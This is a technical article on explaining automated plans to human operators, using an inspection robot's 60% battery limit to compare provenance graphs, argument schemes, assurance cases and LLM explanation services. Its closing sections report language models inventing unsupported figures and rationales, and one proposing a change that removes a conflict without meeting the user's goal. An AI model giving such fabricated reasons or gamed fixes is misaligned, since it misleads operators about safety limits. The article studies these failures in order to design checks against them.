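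3. It groups the remaining facts by topic, puts them in order and joins them into sentences.

Deleting shared facts shortens the text but can remove context. If both the robot's plans assume that the west exit is closed, the algorithm drops that assumption and everything attached to it. An operator would learn that the plans differ in time and charge, but not that the charge matters because the exit is closed.

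The evaluation compared ACXON with an older algorithm that described each plan separately, using 30 pairs of plans from three competition domains. At the highest level of detail, ACXON reduced the average number of facts from about 306 to 91 and the listening time, estimated from word counts, from 13 minutes to just over 4. At the lowest level, ACXON's text was slightly longer, about 9 seconds instead of 5, because it included a comparison of the two plans. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues accept that four minutes is still too long and suggest starting with the short version. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

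### Giving operators only what they lack

A full derivation of the 60% may contain a lot that the operator already knows. The method of model reconciliation, which corrects a user's model until the plan makes sense, was designed to leave such things out. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, restate it in logic:

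```
Given:  KBa ⊨ φ   and   KBh ⊭ φ
Find:   ε ⊆ KBa   such that   (KBh ∪ ε) \ γ ⊨ φ
```

- KBa is the system's knowledge base, a set of logical formulas.
- KBh is the user's knowledge base, as far as the system can tell.
- φ is the statement to explain. The sign ⊨ means "entails": in the usual sense, φ must be true whenever every formula in the knowledge base is true.
- ε is the explanation, a set of formulas from KBa that is enough to establish φ.
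- γ contains the user's formulas that have to go because they contradict ε.

Several explanations may meet these conditions, so the program looks for the one that minimizes some measure, such as the number of formulas in ε or the number of those formulas that are new to the user. Because the knowledge bases are sets of formulas, they can include knowledge that is not in a planning model.

Suppose φ is "the limit is 60". If KBa contains only the planning model, the limit is a bare fact and the only explanation is to repeat it. Vasileiou and colleagues compare trivial explanations of this kind to a parent's "because I said so". If an engineer replaces the bare fact with contextual ones, KBa contains five formulas that together entail φ:

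1. The trip uses 25 points.
2. The sensor margin is 15 points.
3. The west exit is closed.
4. If the west exit is closed, the escape allowance is 20 points.
5. The limit is the sum of the trip, the escape allowance and the sensor margin.

An operator who knows everything except the third and fourth formulas needs only those two. If the operator also believes that the exit is open, that belief goes into γ. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) includes the removed formulas in the explanation, which becomes a pair of sets, one to add and one to drop. This is better for the operator, who might otherwise learn the new fact without noticing that it contradicts an existing belief.

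If the bare fact "the limit is 60" stays in KBa beside the five formulas, it is still the lowest-cost explanation, because one new formula costs less than two. The engineer must therefore remove it or give it a high cost, which the framework allows. That cost should depend on the question, since someone who only wants to know why the robot recharges may be content with the number.

Like the original version of model reconciliation, this one assumes that the system's knowledge is correct. If the west exit has reopened but nobody has updated KBa, the system will tell an operator who has just walked through the exit to drop a true belief. This mistake is easier to catch with contextual facts, because the operator can check "the west exit is closed" by looking at the exit but has nothing to check "the limit is 60" against.

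Reasons make explanations longer, which favors the logical version over the older search through planning models by Chakraborti and colleagues. On block-stacking problems with six-step plans, the logical version took about one second whether the explanation had two parts or ten, while the older method's time rose from half a second to 500 seconds. But long plans slow the logical version down. With 26 steps, it needed 70 to 85 seconds, while the older method could still find short explanations in about one second.

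For tasks with durations and continuous change, Vasileiou and colleagues use a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false statements. Most of their test cases took less than a second, but the method can explain only why such a plan is valid, not why it is the best. For the inspection robot, it could show that the 55-minute plan works but not that every shorter plan fails.

### Tracing a plan back to its sources

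Logical reconciliation treats every premise in KBa as equally reliable. To decide whether to trust the 70% starting charge, an engineer needs its provenance, a record of where it came from. The web standards body W3C publishes PROV-O, a vocabulary for describing provenance, with three main classes. Entities are things such as documents, measurements and beliefs; activities produce or use entities; and agents are the people or machines responsible.

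Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, extended SHOP3, a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions. While it plans, the extended version records which action makes each precondition true, which part of the planning model led to each step, and which source supplied each starting fact. The software that prepares the planning problem has to label the starting facts with their sources, because the planner can't discover them. A second program translates these records into PROV-O:

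| In the plan | PROV-O class | Inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Activity | Inspecting tank B |
| Whoever performs it | Agent | The robot |
| Belief about the world | Entity | The starting charge is 70% |
| Information source | Entity | The battery gauge |

Relations join these into a graph. An action *used* a belief, a belief *was generated by* an action, and a belief *was derived from* a source. PROV-O normally describes past activities, but here it describes plans that the robot may never carry out.

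People can then rate the sources, and the program passes the ratings through the graph. A step gets the lowest rating among its inputs if it needs all of them, or the highest if any one is enough. In an example by Friedman and colleagues, an aircraft and a rover can each photograph the same site. The rover's part of the plan relies on a terrain map rated 0.20, and the aircraft's part relies on an elevation map rated 0.80. The goal gets 0.80 because either vehicle can achieve it.

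The 60% limit depends on three figures, so it gets the lowest of their ratings. If the analysts rate the measured trip and sensor figures at 0.9 and the estimated escape figure at 0.6, the limit gets 0.6, and an engineer can see that the escape figure should be improved first. These ratings are not probabilities. If three independent figures each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 51%, but the rule would give 0.80. Friedman and colleagues mention that Bayesian methods, which calculate with probabilities, could replace the rule.

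The same graph can show what depends on a source. For each belief or action *m*, the program works out E(*m*), a list of sets of assumptions, any one of which is enough to support *m*. When a user refutes some assumptions *N*, the program keeps only the sets that don't contain any of them:

```
E(m)/N = { S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅ }
```

If no set is left, *m* has lost its support. Refuting the terrain map still leaves the aircraft's route to the goal. The robot's 60% has only one supporting set, made up of the trip figure, the sensor margin and the closed exit, so refuting the closed exit removes its only support.

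That calculation assumes the graph includes the reasons for the limit, which the extended SHOP3 does not record. It can trace a step to a part of the planning model but not to where that part came from. Friedman and colleagues think this source information would be simple to add, because version-control software already stores who edited the file. That would identify the person who typed 60 but not their reason, so the graph would also need a link to the context record. The graph also can't be used to explain why the robot didn't do something else, because it contains only what is in the plan. The published examples are small, and a plan with hundreds of nodes would be too large to display without a summary.

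### Reopening the west exit

Suppose the control room reports that the west exit has reopened. An engineer can work out the effects in four steps:

1. **Retract the old premise.** Without `west_exit(closed)`, the 20-point allowance and the 60% limit lose their support. There is no new limit yet, because the absence of a report that the exit is closed doesn't show that it is open. The planning model should keep the 60 for now, which is safe because it covers the longer route.
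2. **Add the new premise with its source.** The engineer enters `west_exit(open)`, who reported it and when. The program derives an escape allowance of 5 points and a limit of 45.
3. **List what depends on the limit.** This includes the precondition for inspecting tank B, the recharge and the plan's duration. The trip figure, the sensor margin and the order of the tanks stay as they were.
4. **Plan again on a copy of the model.** The dependency records show that the recharge may no longer be necessary, but it takes the planner to find the new plan.

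| | West exit closed | West exit open |
|---|---|---|
| Escape allowance | 20 points | 5 points |
| Limit for tank B | 25 + 20 + 15 = 60% | 25 + 5 + 15 = 45% |
| Charge after tank A | 50% | 50% |
| Plan | Tank A, recharge, tank B | Tank A, tank B |
| Time | 55 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Charge left after tank B | At least 35% | 25% |

The lead hazard analyst, who owns the limit, must approve the new value before the planner uses it. The control room can confirm that the exit is open but has no authority over how much reserve the robot carries. A waiver from the safety manager would cover only one trip.

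Before approving a change, the analyst has to consider what the rules leave out. The rules treat the exit as open or closed for the whole trip. If it closed again just after the robot had left for tank B with 50%, the robot would be ten percentage points short of what the long route requires. The analyst might accept 45% only if the control room promises to keep the exit open during inspections, or reject it if the exit is open for just one afternoon.

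None of the systems described above includes such an approval step. The tool by Friedman and colleagues lets users refute any source to see what would happen, which is useful as long as the results stay out of the live planning model. A plant could enforce the separation with one more rule:

```
planner_limit(P) :- charge_limit(L), approved_limit(A),
                    P is max(L, A).
```

The planner uses either the limit derived from the current premises or the limit the analyst last approved, whichever is higher. When the exit reopens, the derived limit falls to 45, but the planner keeps using 60 until the analyst approves the lower limit. If the exit closes again, the derived limit returns to 60 and takes effect at once, so a change that makes the robot more cautious doesn't have to wait for approval.

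The approval needs to specify when it ends as well as when it starts. If it remains in force after the exit closes, the next report of a reopening will lower the limit to 45 without further review. The analyst should decide whether to allow this or require a new approval for each reopening.

The engineer should also keep the retracted premise instead of deleting it. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues store the period during which each fact holds, and the plant could do the same for the state of the exit, the approvals and the limit. If the robot fails on an escape route, an investigator can find out which limit applied when the robot left, which premises supported that limit and who had approved it.

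## Semi-formal encodings: arguments, assurance cases and structured notes

Prolog rules can add up 25, 20 and 15, but they are poorly suited to expressing an analyst's doubt about the 20, or the view that an escape reserve is worth half an hour of charging. A semi-formal encoding states these in ordinary language and formalizes only the structure around them. A program can check part of that structure, such as whether every claim has some evidence attached, but people have to judge how good the evidence is.

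Risk files for medical devices show how checking is divided between software and people. *Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (Diller, Esslinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that sets out the controls for each security risk as a tree, with the concrete measures at the bottom. Software checks that the file is structurally complete. In the paper's example, a hospital introduces a password policy, on the assumption that nobody has stuck the password to the device on a Post-it note. A program can confirm that the file has an entry for assumptions, but a person has to check the device to see whether this one is true.

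### Argument schemes

An argument scheme is a template for a common pattern of reasoning. It has premises, a conclusion and critical questions, which are the standard ways to challenge an argument of that pattern. An argument stands only while its supporters can answer the critical questions that people raise.

Mahesar and Parsons (2020), in *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, wrote schemes for explaining plans. Mahesar (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, a follow-up written with Parsons, simplified them and added a dialogue between user and planner:

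| What the scheme explains | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Its preconditions hold in the current state | The planner can execute it now |
| A state | An action in the previous state removes some facts and adds others, which gives this state | The state is true |
| A goal | An action leads to a new state, and the goal holds there | The action achieves the goal |
| A whole plan | The actions lead from the initial state to a final state in which all the goals hold | The plan solves the problem |

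Each scheme answers one critical question, and all four questions begin "Is it possible". The user first asks whether the plan could be a solution and gets the argument for the whole plan. They can then question any action, state or goal in it. Formally, a question attacks an argument, and the answer attacks the question. A program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. The argument for the plan is accepted exactly when the plan is valid.

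For the inspection robot, the action scheme yields the argument that the robot can recharge because it is at the charger. This is true but doesn't answer the operator's question, which was why the robot is recharging. In the 2020 version of the scheme, the action also had to achieve a goal, and its conclusion was that the planner should execute the action. That version doesn't fit the recharge either, because a charged battery isn't one of the robot's goals. Causal links explain the recharge better because they connect it to the later inspection.

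The guarantee also depends on Mahesar's assumption that the user believes only the facts in the planning model, which excludes any operator who knows about the west exit. The dialogue does not allow the user to ask "Why 60%?" or to question anything in the initial state, including the 70% reading. If the user stops asking questions, the outcome is recorded as "Explanation is acceptable", even if they gave up because their question was not permitted.

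Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, use a broader scheme. In the current circumstances, we should perform an action, which will bring about new circumstances, which will realise a goal, which will promote a value. The value is the reason why the goal is desirable. The scheme comes with 16 critical questions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon add another for outcomes that depend on somebody else's choice. Here are seven of them, applied to the robot:

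| Critical question | Version for the robot | Can the planning model answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action possible? | Can the robot recharge after tank A? | Yes |
| Are there other ways to realise the goal? | Can it inspect both tanks without recharging? | Yes, for alternatives in the model |
| Does the action have the stated consequences? | Does the trip to tank B really use 25 points? | No, it only contains the assumption |
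| Does the action harm some other value? | Does frequent charging wear out the battery? | Only if the model tracks wear |
| Are the circumstances true? | Is the starting charge really 70%? | No |
| Is the value legitimate? | Should an escape reserve outweigh half an hour? | No |
| Will others do their part? | Will the control room keep the west exit open? | No |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign eight of the original 16 questions to a stage they call problem formulation, in which people decide which facts, actions and values are relevant. In automated planning, the model builder finishes that stage before the planner starts, so half of these standard challenges to a decision concern the model builder's choices rather than the planner's.

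### A scheme for justifying a constraint

An operator who asks "Why 60%?" needs an argument for a rule. The nearest precedent may be Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, which covers obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In Oren's model, a permission can override an obligation, much as a waiver overrides the charge limit. But the schemes are used to derive preferences between courses of action from rules, whereas the operator wants to know what supports the rule.

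Researchers have written schemes for particular fields before. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) describes one for proposing a medical treatment, which has its own critical questions. A scheme for constraints might look like this, although it is only an illustration and nobody has tested it:

- **Hazard:** A robot that sets off for tank B with too little charge could be stranded in an emergency.
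- **Amount:** The robot needs 25 points for the trip, 20 for the escape route and 15 for sensor error.
- **Conditions:** The west exit is closed, the trip still uses 25 points, and the sensor is accurate to within 15.
- **Authority:** The lead hazard analyst has approved the limit.
- **Conclusion:** The planning model should require 60% charge at the start of `inspect-tank-b`.

Its critical questions would go to different people:

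1. Is the hazard credible, and do the three amounts cover everything the robot needs? (Hazard analysts)
2. Do the conditions hold today? (Control room and maintenance team)
3. Could another measure control the hazard at a lower cost? (Plant engineers)
4. Did the analyst approve this version of the argument? (Approval records)
5. Does the planning model contain the limit that the argument supports? (A program can check)

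The plant also needs a rule for questions that nobody can answer. In Mahesar's dialogue, a planner that can't produce an argument loses, and the plan counts as invalid. But a safety limit should stay in force when a question goes unanswered. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the recharge by asking a hard question when the analyst is unavailable.

### The 60% limit as an assurance case

An approver has to accept the robot as a whole and needs to see how the reasons fit together. An assurance case sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). It has six core elements:

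- A **goal** is a claim.
- A **strategy** describes how supporting goals establish the goal above them.
- A **solution** is a reference to evidence.
- A **context** gives information that limits or clarifies a claim.
- An **assumption** is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A **justification** gives the author's reason for a claim or strategy.

A fragment for the charge limit would have goal G1 at the top, with an arrow down to strategy S1. Arrows lead from S1 to goals G2, G3 and G4, and from each of these to its own solution. Context C1 and assumption A1 sit beside G1, and justification J1 sits beside G3.

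| Node | Text | Link to the precondition `(>= (charge ?r) 60)` | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A robot that leaves for tank B with 60% charge can escape in an emergency | The whole condition | What is the limit for? |
| C1 | The limit applies to trips to tank B | The action that contains it | Does tank A need 60% too? |
| A1 | The long escape route stays clear during the trip | None | When would 60% be too little? |
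| S1 | Argument over each use of charge | The number 60 | How did the analysts reach 60? |
| G2 | 25 points cover the round trip | 25 of the 60 | What does the trip need? |
| G3 | 20 points cover the long escape route | 20 of the 60 | How much is for escape? |
| J1 | The west exit is closed | The reason for the 20 | Why plan for the long route? |
| G4 | 15 points cover sensor error | 15 of the 60 | What if the gauge is wrong? |
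| Sn1, Sn2, Sn3 | Trip measurements, escape-route estimate, sensor tests | Evidence for each part | How do you know? |

A program can check a diagram like this against the standard's rules. No goal may support itself, even indirectly, and a solution may support a goal but not a strategy, so attaching the sensor tests directly to S1 would be an error. But the program would not detect that someone had typed 10 in G3 instead of 20, because it treats the figures only as text. According to the standard, using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

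The evidence in an assurance case can itself be formal. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses formal methods to produce it. The plant could attach a proof that no valid plan starts the trip to tank B below 60%, and leave the rest of the argument in prose.

The argument in the fragment is that 60% is enough, which would also be true of 90%. It doesn't show that the recharge is needed, a gap that matters more to operators than to approvers. If the west exit reopens, G1 is still true, because a robot with enough charge for the long route can take the short one. J1 is now false, but under the standard a justification doesn't alter the meaning of the claim beside it. The safety argument still holds, as it should, but nothing in it indicates that the recharge may now be unnecessary.

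To expose this, the author could add a goal stating that no lower limit would be enough, with the closed exit as an assumption. When the exit reopened, the new goal would fail but G1 would still hold. Safety engineers have little reason to argue that a limit is no stricter than necessary, so someone would have to ask them to.

### Making the case queryable

Large assurance cases are hard to keep current by hand. In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) warn that poorly managed cases create false confidence. They translated the GSN standard into an ontology with 468 assertions and 58 rules. To reduce interpretation errors, they reviewed the whole standard three times and recorded the reason for each translation beside the original text.

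One rule marks a claim as invalid if it depends on an invalid assumption. If scaffolding blocked the long escape route and somebody marked A1 as invalid, the software would mark G1 as invalid too. A valid assumption does not by itself make a claim valid, so confirming that the route is clear would not certify G1.

Users can also query the case. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 test questions for assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors, and turned each into a database query. One query finds bottom-level claims that have no evidence. Another finds evidence more than 180 days old, which could reveal an outdated sensor test at the plant.

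Their evaluation covers the ontology itself. A scanner for common design faults found several, and they fixed most of them. A reasoner found no contradictions in a representative set of data, and specialists gave comments. This is good evidence that the translation is consistent and that the queries can retrieve what they should. They did not measure whether engineers maintain cases better with the tool or whether anyone understands a decision better, and none of the 15 questions comes from an operator.

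They also state that they don't verify the text inside the nodes. If G3 read "20 points are enough because they always have been", the software would not flag it.

### One decision on one day

An operator who wants to know why the robot is charging this afternoon might object that an assurance case is about safety in general. The GSN standard supports this objection. It defines an assurance case as an argument that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment", which covers all trips to tank B without singling out any particular one.

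The fragment above can't explain this afternoon's recharge on its own, because it doesn't mention the 50% charge after tank A. The planner's explanation includes that fact and ends at the precondition, where the assurance case begins. Together, they explain the recharge all the way from today's battery level to the sensor tests. This answers the objection for any decision that a documented limit forces, provided somebody has linked the limit to the assurance case.

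The question is harder to answer when the decision depends on today's conditions. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues observe that engineers usually keep assurance arguments separate from running processes. On the OntoGSN website, they propose using the assurance case to monitor a system while it runs. This could help with A1 if a sensor or a guard reported whether the escape route was clear. Without such reports, the case contains only the assumption that the route is clear, and the operator has to call the control room.

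The objection is strongest for exceptions. A supervisor may want to send the robot out with 55%, for example. The case supports 60% but contains no claim about 55%, so it doesn't show whether 55% is safe. The safety manager needs a separate short argument for that trip, such as that the robot would need only 45% with the west exit open all evening. The manager should keep this argument with the waiver, not in the general case.

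Many decisions also have nothing to do with safety. No node records why the model minimises time rather than battery wear, and building an assurance case for that choice would waste effort.

### Structured notes

For choices like that, a structured note is usually enough. NASA's *STS-120 Flight Rules* (2007), written for a Space Shuttle mission, is a good example. Each numbered rule appears in capitals, followed by the reason in ordinary sentences, the related rules and reviews, and the number of the change request. One rule concerns re-entry with a damaged heat shield, when the crew might fly with the nose higher than usual to reduce heating. According to the note, analysts chose an angle of 43 degrees, one degree below the limit, to allow for winds, misaligned instruments and flight control. The note includes a warning that their heating software isn't valid at such angles, so somebody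 would have to do more analysis first.

The minimum is a tagged comment in the planning model or a row in a table:

```
; WHY-12  60 = 25 trip + 20 escape + 15 sensor error
;         Source: hazard analysis
;         Owner: lead hazard analyst
;         Review if: west exit reopens
(at start (>= (charge ?r) 60))
```

A tagged note is better than an ordinary comment because a short script can report any number without a note and any note without an owner. If the script also stores a copy of the line each note describes, it can flag the note when the line changes, without interpreting the reasons in it.

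A note is enough when the reason is short, undisputed and independent of other reasons. Otherwise, the note should point to a longer document. For example, NASA's *Rationales for the Lightning Flight-Commit Criteria* (2010) gives the reasons for one set of launch rules in 248 pages, including 24 pages of references.

### Choosing a form

The ratings below are judgements based on these examples, not measurements.

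| Form | Effort | What a program can check | Who can read it | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured note | Minutes, once someone knows the reason | Missing fields and changed lines | Anyone | Two notes can conflict unnoticed |
| Argument scheme | Longer, because someone must answer the critical questions | Whether each question has an answer | Anyone | The objection and the reply both stay on record |
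| Assurance case | High, and authors need training | Loops, wrong links and missing evidence | Readers who know the notation | Authors can mark claims as challenged or defeated |
| Formal encoding | Highest, and usually needs a specialist | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Specialists, unless software translates it | Someone must resolve contradictions first |

Semi-formal methods save effort in writing but can require more in review. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) calls manual checking of informal cases difficult, expensive and error-prone, so it recommends formal methods. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores a less expensive option, in which language models review GSN cases. A language model can read the prose in the nodes, so it might detect a 10 in G3 that should be 20, but it can't detect that the escape route is longer than the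 analysts thought.

Semi-formal methods have their clearest advantage when people disagree. Suppose a technician thinks the sensor error can exceed 15 points in hot weather. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an engineer can't simply add this belief to the Prolog premises beside the old one. In GSN, the technician can attach a challenge to G4 and cite the readings that support it. The standard advises choosing carefully what to challenge. If the sensor tests were accurate but took place in a cool workshop, the technician should challenge the link between the tests and the claim, not the tests themselves. The disagreement then stays visible until someone tests the sensor in the heat.

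The robot's plant could reasonably use several forms at once. The 60% limit justifies an assurance case because it protects the robot's escape and an approver has to accept it. A few Prolog rules could check its arithmetic. The 30-minute charging time needs only a note. The rule that tank A comes before tank B can also have only a note for now, because nobody can derive it formally without knowing the reason for it.

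## Producing the answer

An operator beside the charger has no time to open a planning model, read an assurance case and telephone the control room. The operator can instead ask an explanation service, which is software that takes a question in ordinary words, gets each part of the answer from the source that holds it, and returns the parts together.

### A wrapper around the planner

In 2019, *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* proposed building explanation software as a wrapper around whatever planner a company already uses. It argued that people accountable for a dangerous operation won't trust an explanation from a planner or model other than the one they have checked.

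The prototype answers contrastive questions by adding the user's alternative as a constraint to a copy of the planning model and planning again. It then uses the validator VAL to check the new plan against the original model, because a faulty edit to the copy could have loosened a rule. The user sees which actions were kept, removed or added.

If the question is about a particular moment in the plan, the wrapper also accounts for actions still under way, such as a second robot that is about to reach a shelf. Similarly, skipping the recharge could save the inspection robot's operator 30 minutes if they ask as the robot arrives at the charger, but only ten if they ask 20 minutes later.

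The proposal assumes that the planning model is correct and acknowledges that comparing two plans doesn't suit every question. Such a comparison doesn't suit "Why 60%?", so the wrapper needs access to both the planner and the context records.

### From question to answer

With both sources available, a service could work like this:

1. Interpret the question and repeat it back in unambiguous words, so that the operator can correct a misunderstanding.
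2. List the statements that a full answer needs, and sort them by whether each could be false with the same planning files.
3. Get the statements about the model from the planner, starting from the robot's current state.
4. Look up the context record for each rule or number in the planner's answer.
5. Check the record's validity conditions with whoever knows today's situation.
6. Put the parts together and mark each one with its origin.
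7. If a record is missing or nobody can confirm a condition, tell the operator so and send the question to a named person.

The planner's answer identifies the exact line that forces the recharge, `(>= (charge ?r) 60)`. The context record for the limit contains the same line, so a program can fetch the record by exact match. Searching the plant's documents for text about recharging would be riskier, because the best match might be the manufacturer's advice on battery care, which would give the operator the wrong reason for the recharge.

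Marking where each part of the answer came from shows the operator how to challenge that part. The model builder can check the arithmetic, the hazard analyst can check the escape allowance, and anyone can go and look at the west exit.

### Asking in ordinary language

Recent systems use language models to interpret questions and word the answers. The framework by Fouilhé and colleagues, which computes conflicts between goals, divides this work among four agents. Each is the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions:

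| Agent | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question suggester | Offers up to three questions that fit the current plan | "Why are the music goals not satisfied?" |
| Question translator | Identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns | "Do I have the time to buy shoes" becomes a "can" question about shopping |
| Goal translator | Writes a new goal as a logical formula | "Never bring kids shopping" becomes a rule that no child is ever at the store |
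| Explanation translator | Words the result that the planning software computed | The parent would need to cancel the sports match |

The framework supports six types of question, which the researchers collected from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. If no plan exists, a user can ask why, or how to make the task solvable. If a plan exists but misses a goal, the user can ask why, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether it can be achieved, and how.

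A dispatcher then sends each question along one of four routes. A question of a supported type goes to the planning software, either directly or, if it mentions a new goal, through the goal translator. A follow-up to an earlier answer goes to the explanation translator, with no new computation. The question translator answers everything else itself, including unsupported questions and messages it can't interpret.

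The question "Why 60%?" would take this last route, to a language model that has a list of goals but no hazard analysis. The model is instructed to reply directly by default when the user's intention is unclear. It might well reply that it can't help, but the design doesn't require it to. In a plant, this route should lead to the context records.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the framework on 131 people recruited online, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 goals with 224 conflicts between them, and participants earned a bonus for satisfying the more valuable goals. One group chose questions from a menu and got template answers, while the other could type freely or pick a suggestion:

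| | Menu and templates | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Questions per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language-model group typed fewer questions because one sentence could cover many goals. Their average of 11.4 questions amounted to about 42 queries to the planning software. They rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. An interface that seems more helpful without leading to better decisions is harmless when planning a family's afternoon, but in a plant it could make operators less careful about checking its answers.

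About 62% of the questions in the language-model group came from the suggester. A plant could use this by having the suggester offer "What does this limit protect?" whenever an operator asks about skipping the recharge.

The researchers also checked 100 questions by hand and found that the question translator had correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91. Most of the errors were in routing, such as sending a question to the explanation translator as a follow-up when it needed a new computation. The researchers didn't measure whether the final wording, where an invented reason would appear, was correct. They also left out the goal translator so that everyone had the same task.

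### Leaving correctness to the solver

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) adds language models to a planner for modular factories. The planner works from an ontology of capabilities, which describes what each machine can do and within what limits. A program translates the ontology into logical and arithmetic conditions for a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that meet all the conditions. The solver returns either a plan or a minimal set of conflicting conditions.

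The language models work before and after this step. They interpret the request, look up capabilities, describe the result and, if there is no plan, propose a change to the ontology, but they never write the plan. A language model's mistake can therefore change the task the solver receives or distort the description of the result, but it can't make the solver accept a plan that breaks the conditions.

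The agents follow a fixed sequence. Vieira da Silva and colleagues considered letting the agents decide which one to call next, but that would not guarantee that a person approved a change before it took effect. In their design, the user confirms the goal before planning starts and must approve any change to the ontology, whether it follows a failed search or a reported breakdown.

The system was tested on 23 cases from a laboratory production line. It fully answered nine of ten questions about capabilities and explained all four solvable tasks. It gave a satisfactory diagnosis every time for three of the four unsolvable tasks. In the other five cases, it changed the ontology with the user's approval until a plan existed.

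The unsatisfactory diagnosis shows that a solver can't guarantee a valid plan will do what the user wanted. The user wanted a workpiece moved to another station, but the request contained a station number that didn't match. In two of five runs, the language model proposed making the destination the same as the starting point. This removed the conflict, so the planner dropped the transport step and returned a valid plan that didn't move the workpiece to another station.

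The inspection robot could run into the same problem with more serious results. If an operator asked for both tanks in 25 minutes, the solver would report a conflict with the 60% limit, and an obvious repair would be to lower the limit to 50%. The operator, who is running late, would gladly approve it. The researchers would count this as a success, because they scored such cases on whether the system made the change and found a plan. An approval step protects the robot only if the right person approves the change, so the service should take that person's name from the context record and send the proposal to them, in this case the lead hazard analyst.

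### Fluent reasons without a source

When language models fail at this task, they typically give a fluent reason that no source supports. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang et al., 2026) describes an assistant that answers scientists' questions about a rover's route. The assistant can run the planner and search mission documents, and its instructions require every factual claim to come from one of its tools or from the user's question.

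When a user asked how much time was left in the rover's 24-hour budget, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 added a breakdown of the route in which the third drilling segment contributed the most spare time, at 1.4 hours, but no tool had produced that number. An unsupported number like this is easy to miss because it looks as precise as the correct figures around it.

The wording of a question can also lead a language model to invent a reason. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) gave a model a student's degree plan and asked why a programming course was not in semester 3, which implied that something prevented it. The model replied that moving the course there would violate the prerequisites of later courses, although the plan would have been just as good with the course in that semester.

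Operators often ask questions like this. Suppose the west exit is open, the analyst has approved a limit of 45%, and an operator asks, "Why can't it go straight to tank B?" The correct answer is that it can. A language model might instead answer that it can't because deep discharge damages batteries.

Invented rationales are harder to catch than invented facts about the plan. An engineer can check a claim about spare time by rerunning the planner, but the planning model contains nothing that would contradict a false reason for the 60% limit.

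### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies stops some inventions and lets others through:

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from retrieved records | Reasons taken from general knowledge | The model fills the gap when there is no record |
| Cite the record | Claims that nobody can trace | The model cites a real record for something it doesn't contain |
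| Check that the reason follows from the record | Unsupported additions | The record itself is wrong |
| Report that there is no recorded reason | Guesses presented as reasons | The lookup fetches an irrelevant record and misses the gap |

The best evidence for retrieval comes from the rover assistant. Ho and colleagues put 115 questions to four versions of it, all using GPT-5.4, and measured how far the answers were faithful to the sources:

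| What the language model had | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| Instructions to keep to the sources, but no access to them | 56.1% |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% |
| Instructions, planning tools and documents | 90.9% |

Another language model scored the answers, and it agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample of 50. The remaining unfaithful answers were about planner behaviour that no document explained, such as the rover's zigzag course when driving towards the sun. Requests for explanations also got less consistent answers than requests for figures. When the researchers reworded a question about how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, some answers gave the correct formula and others gave a rule that the planner doesn't use.

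Citations help only if they are accurate, so a program should attach them. It can cite the exact record it fetched and copy the figures from that record's fields. The rover assistant retrieves code and data by file path, so a reader can trace a cited fact to a specific version of a file.

If the plant has encoded its reasons in Prolog, a program can also check that the limit follows from 25, 20 and 15. No rule connects the limit to battery wear, so battery wear would fail the check as a reason. For records in prose, a plant could use a detector such as the one in *FaithLens* (2025), which judges whether a document supports a claim and explains its verdict. This check is weaker than a Prolog derivation because the detector can misjudge the text.

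A still safer approach is to compute the reasons first and use the language model only to word them. In the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, a solver finds a set of constraints that rule out the user's alternative, and a template turns each constraint into a sentence, for example stating that a subject is compulsory. A program links the constraints that affect the same decisions, and the language model writes a paragraph from the resulting graph. If the solver finds no conflict, the user learns that the alternative is equally good.

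Explanations of degree plans mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons with the graph, and 64% when the language model got the same reasons as a plain list. The plain list was enough when there were fewer than five reasons, so the three parts of the robot's limit wouldn't need a graph. These percentages measure only omissions, so they don't show whether an explanation also added false reasons.

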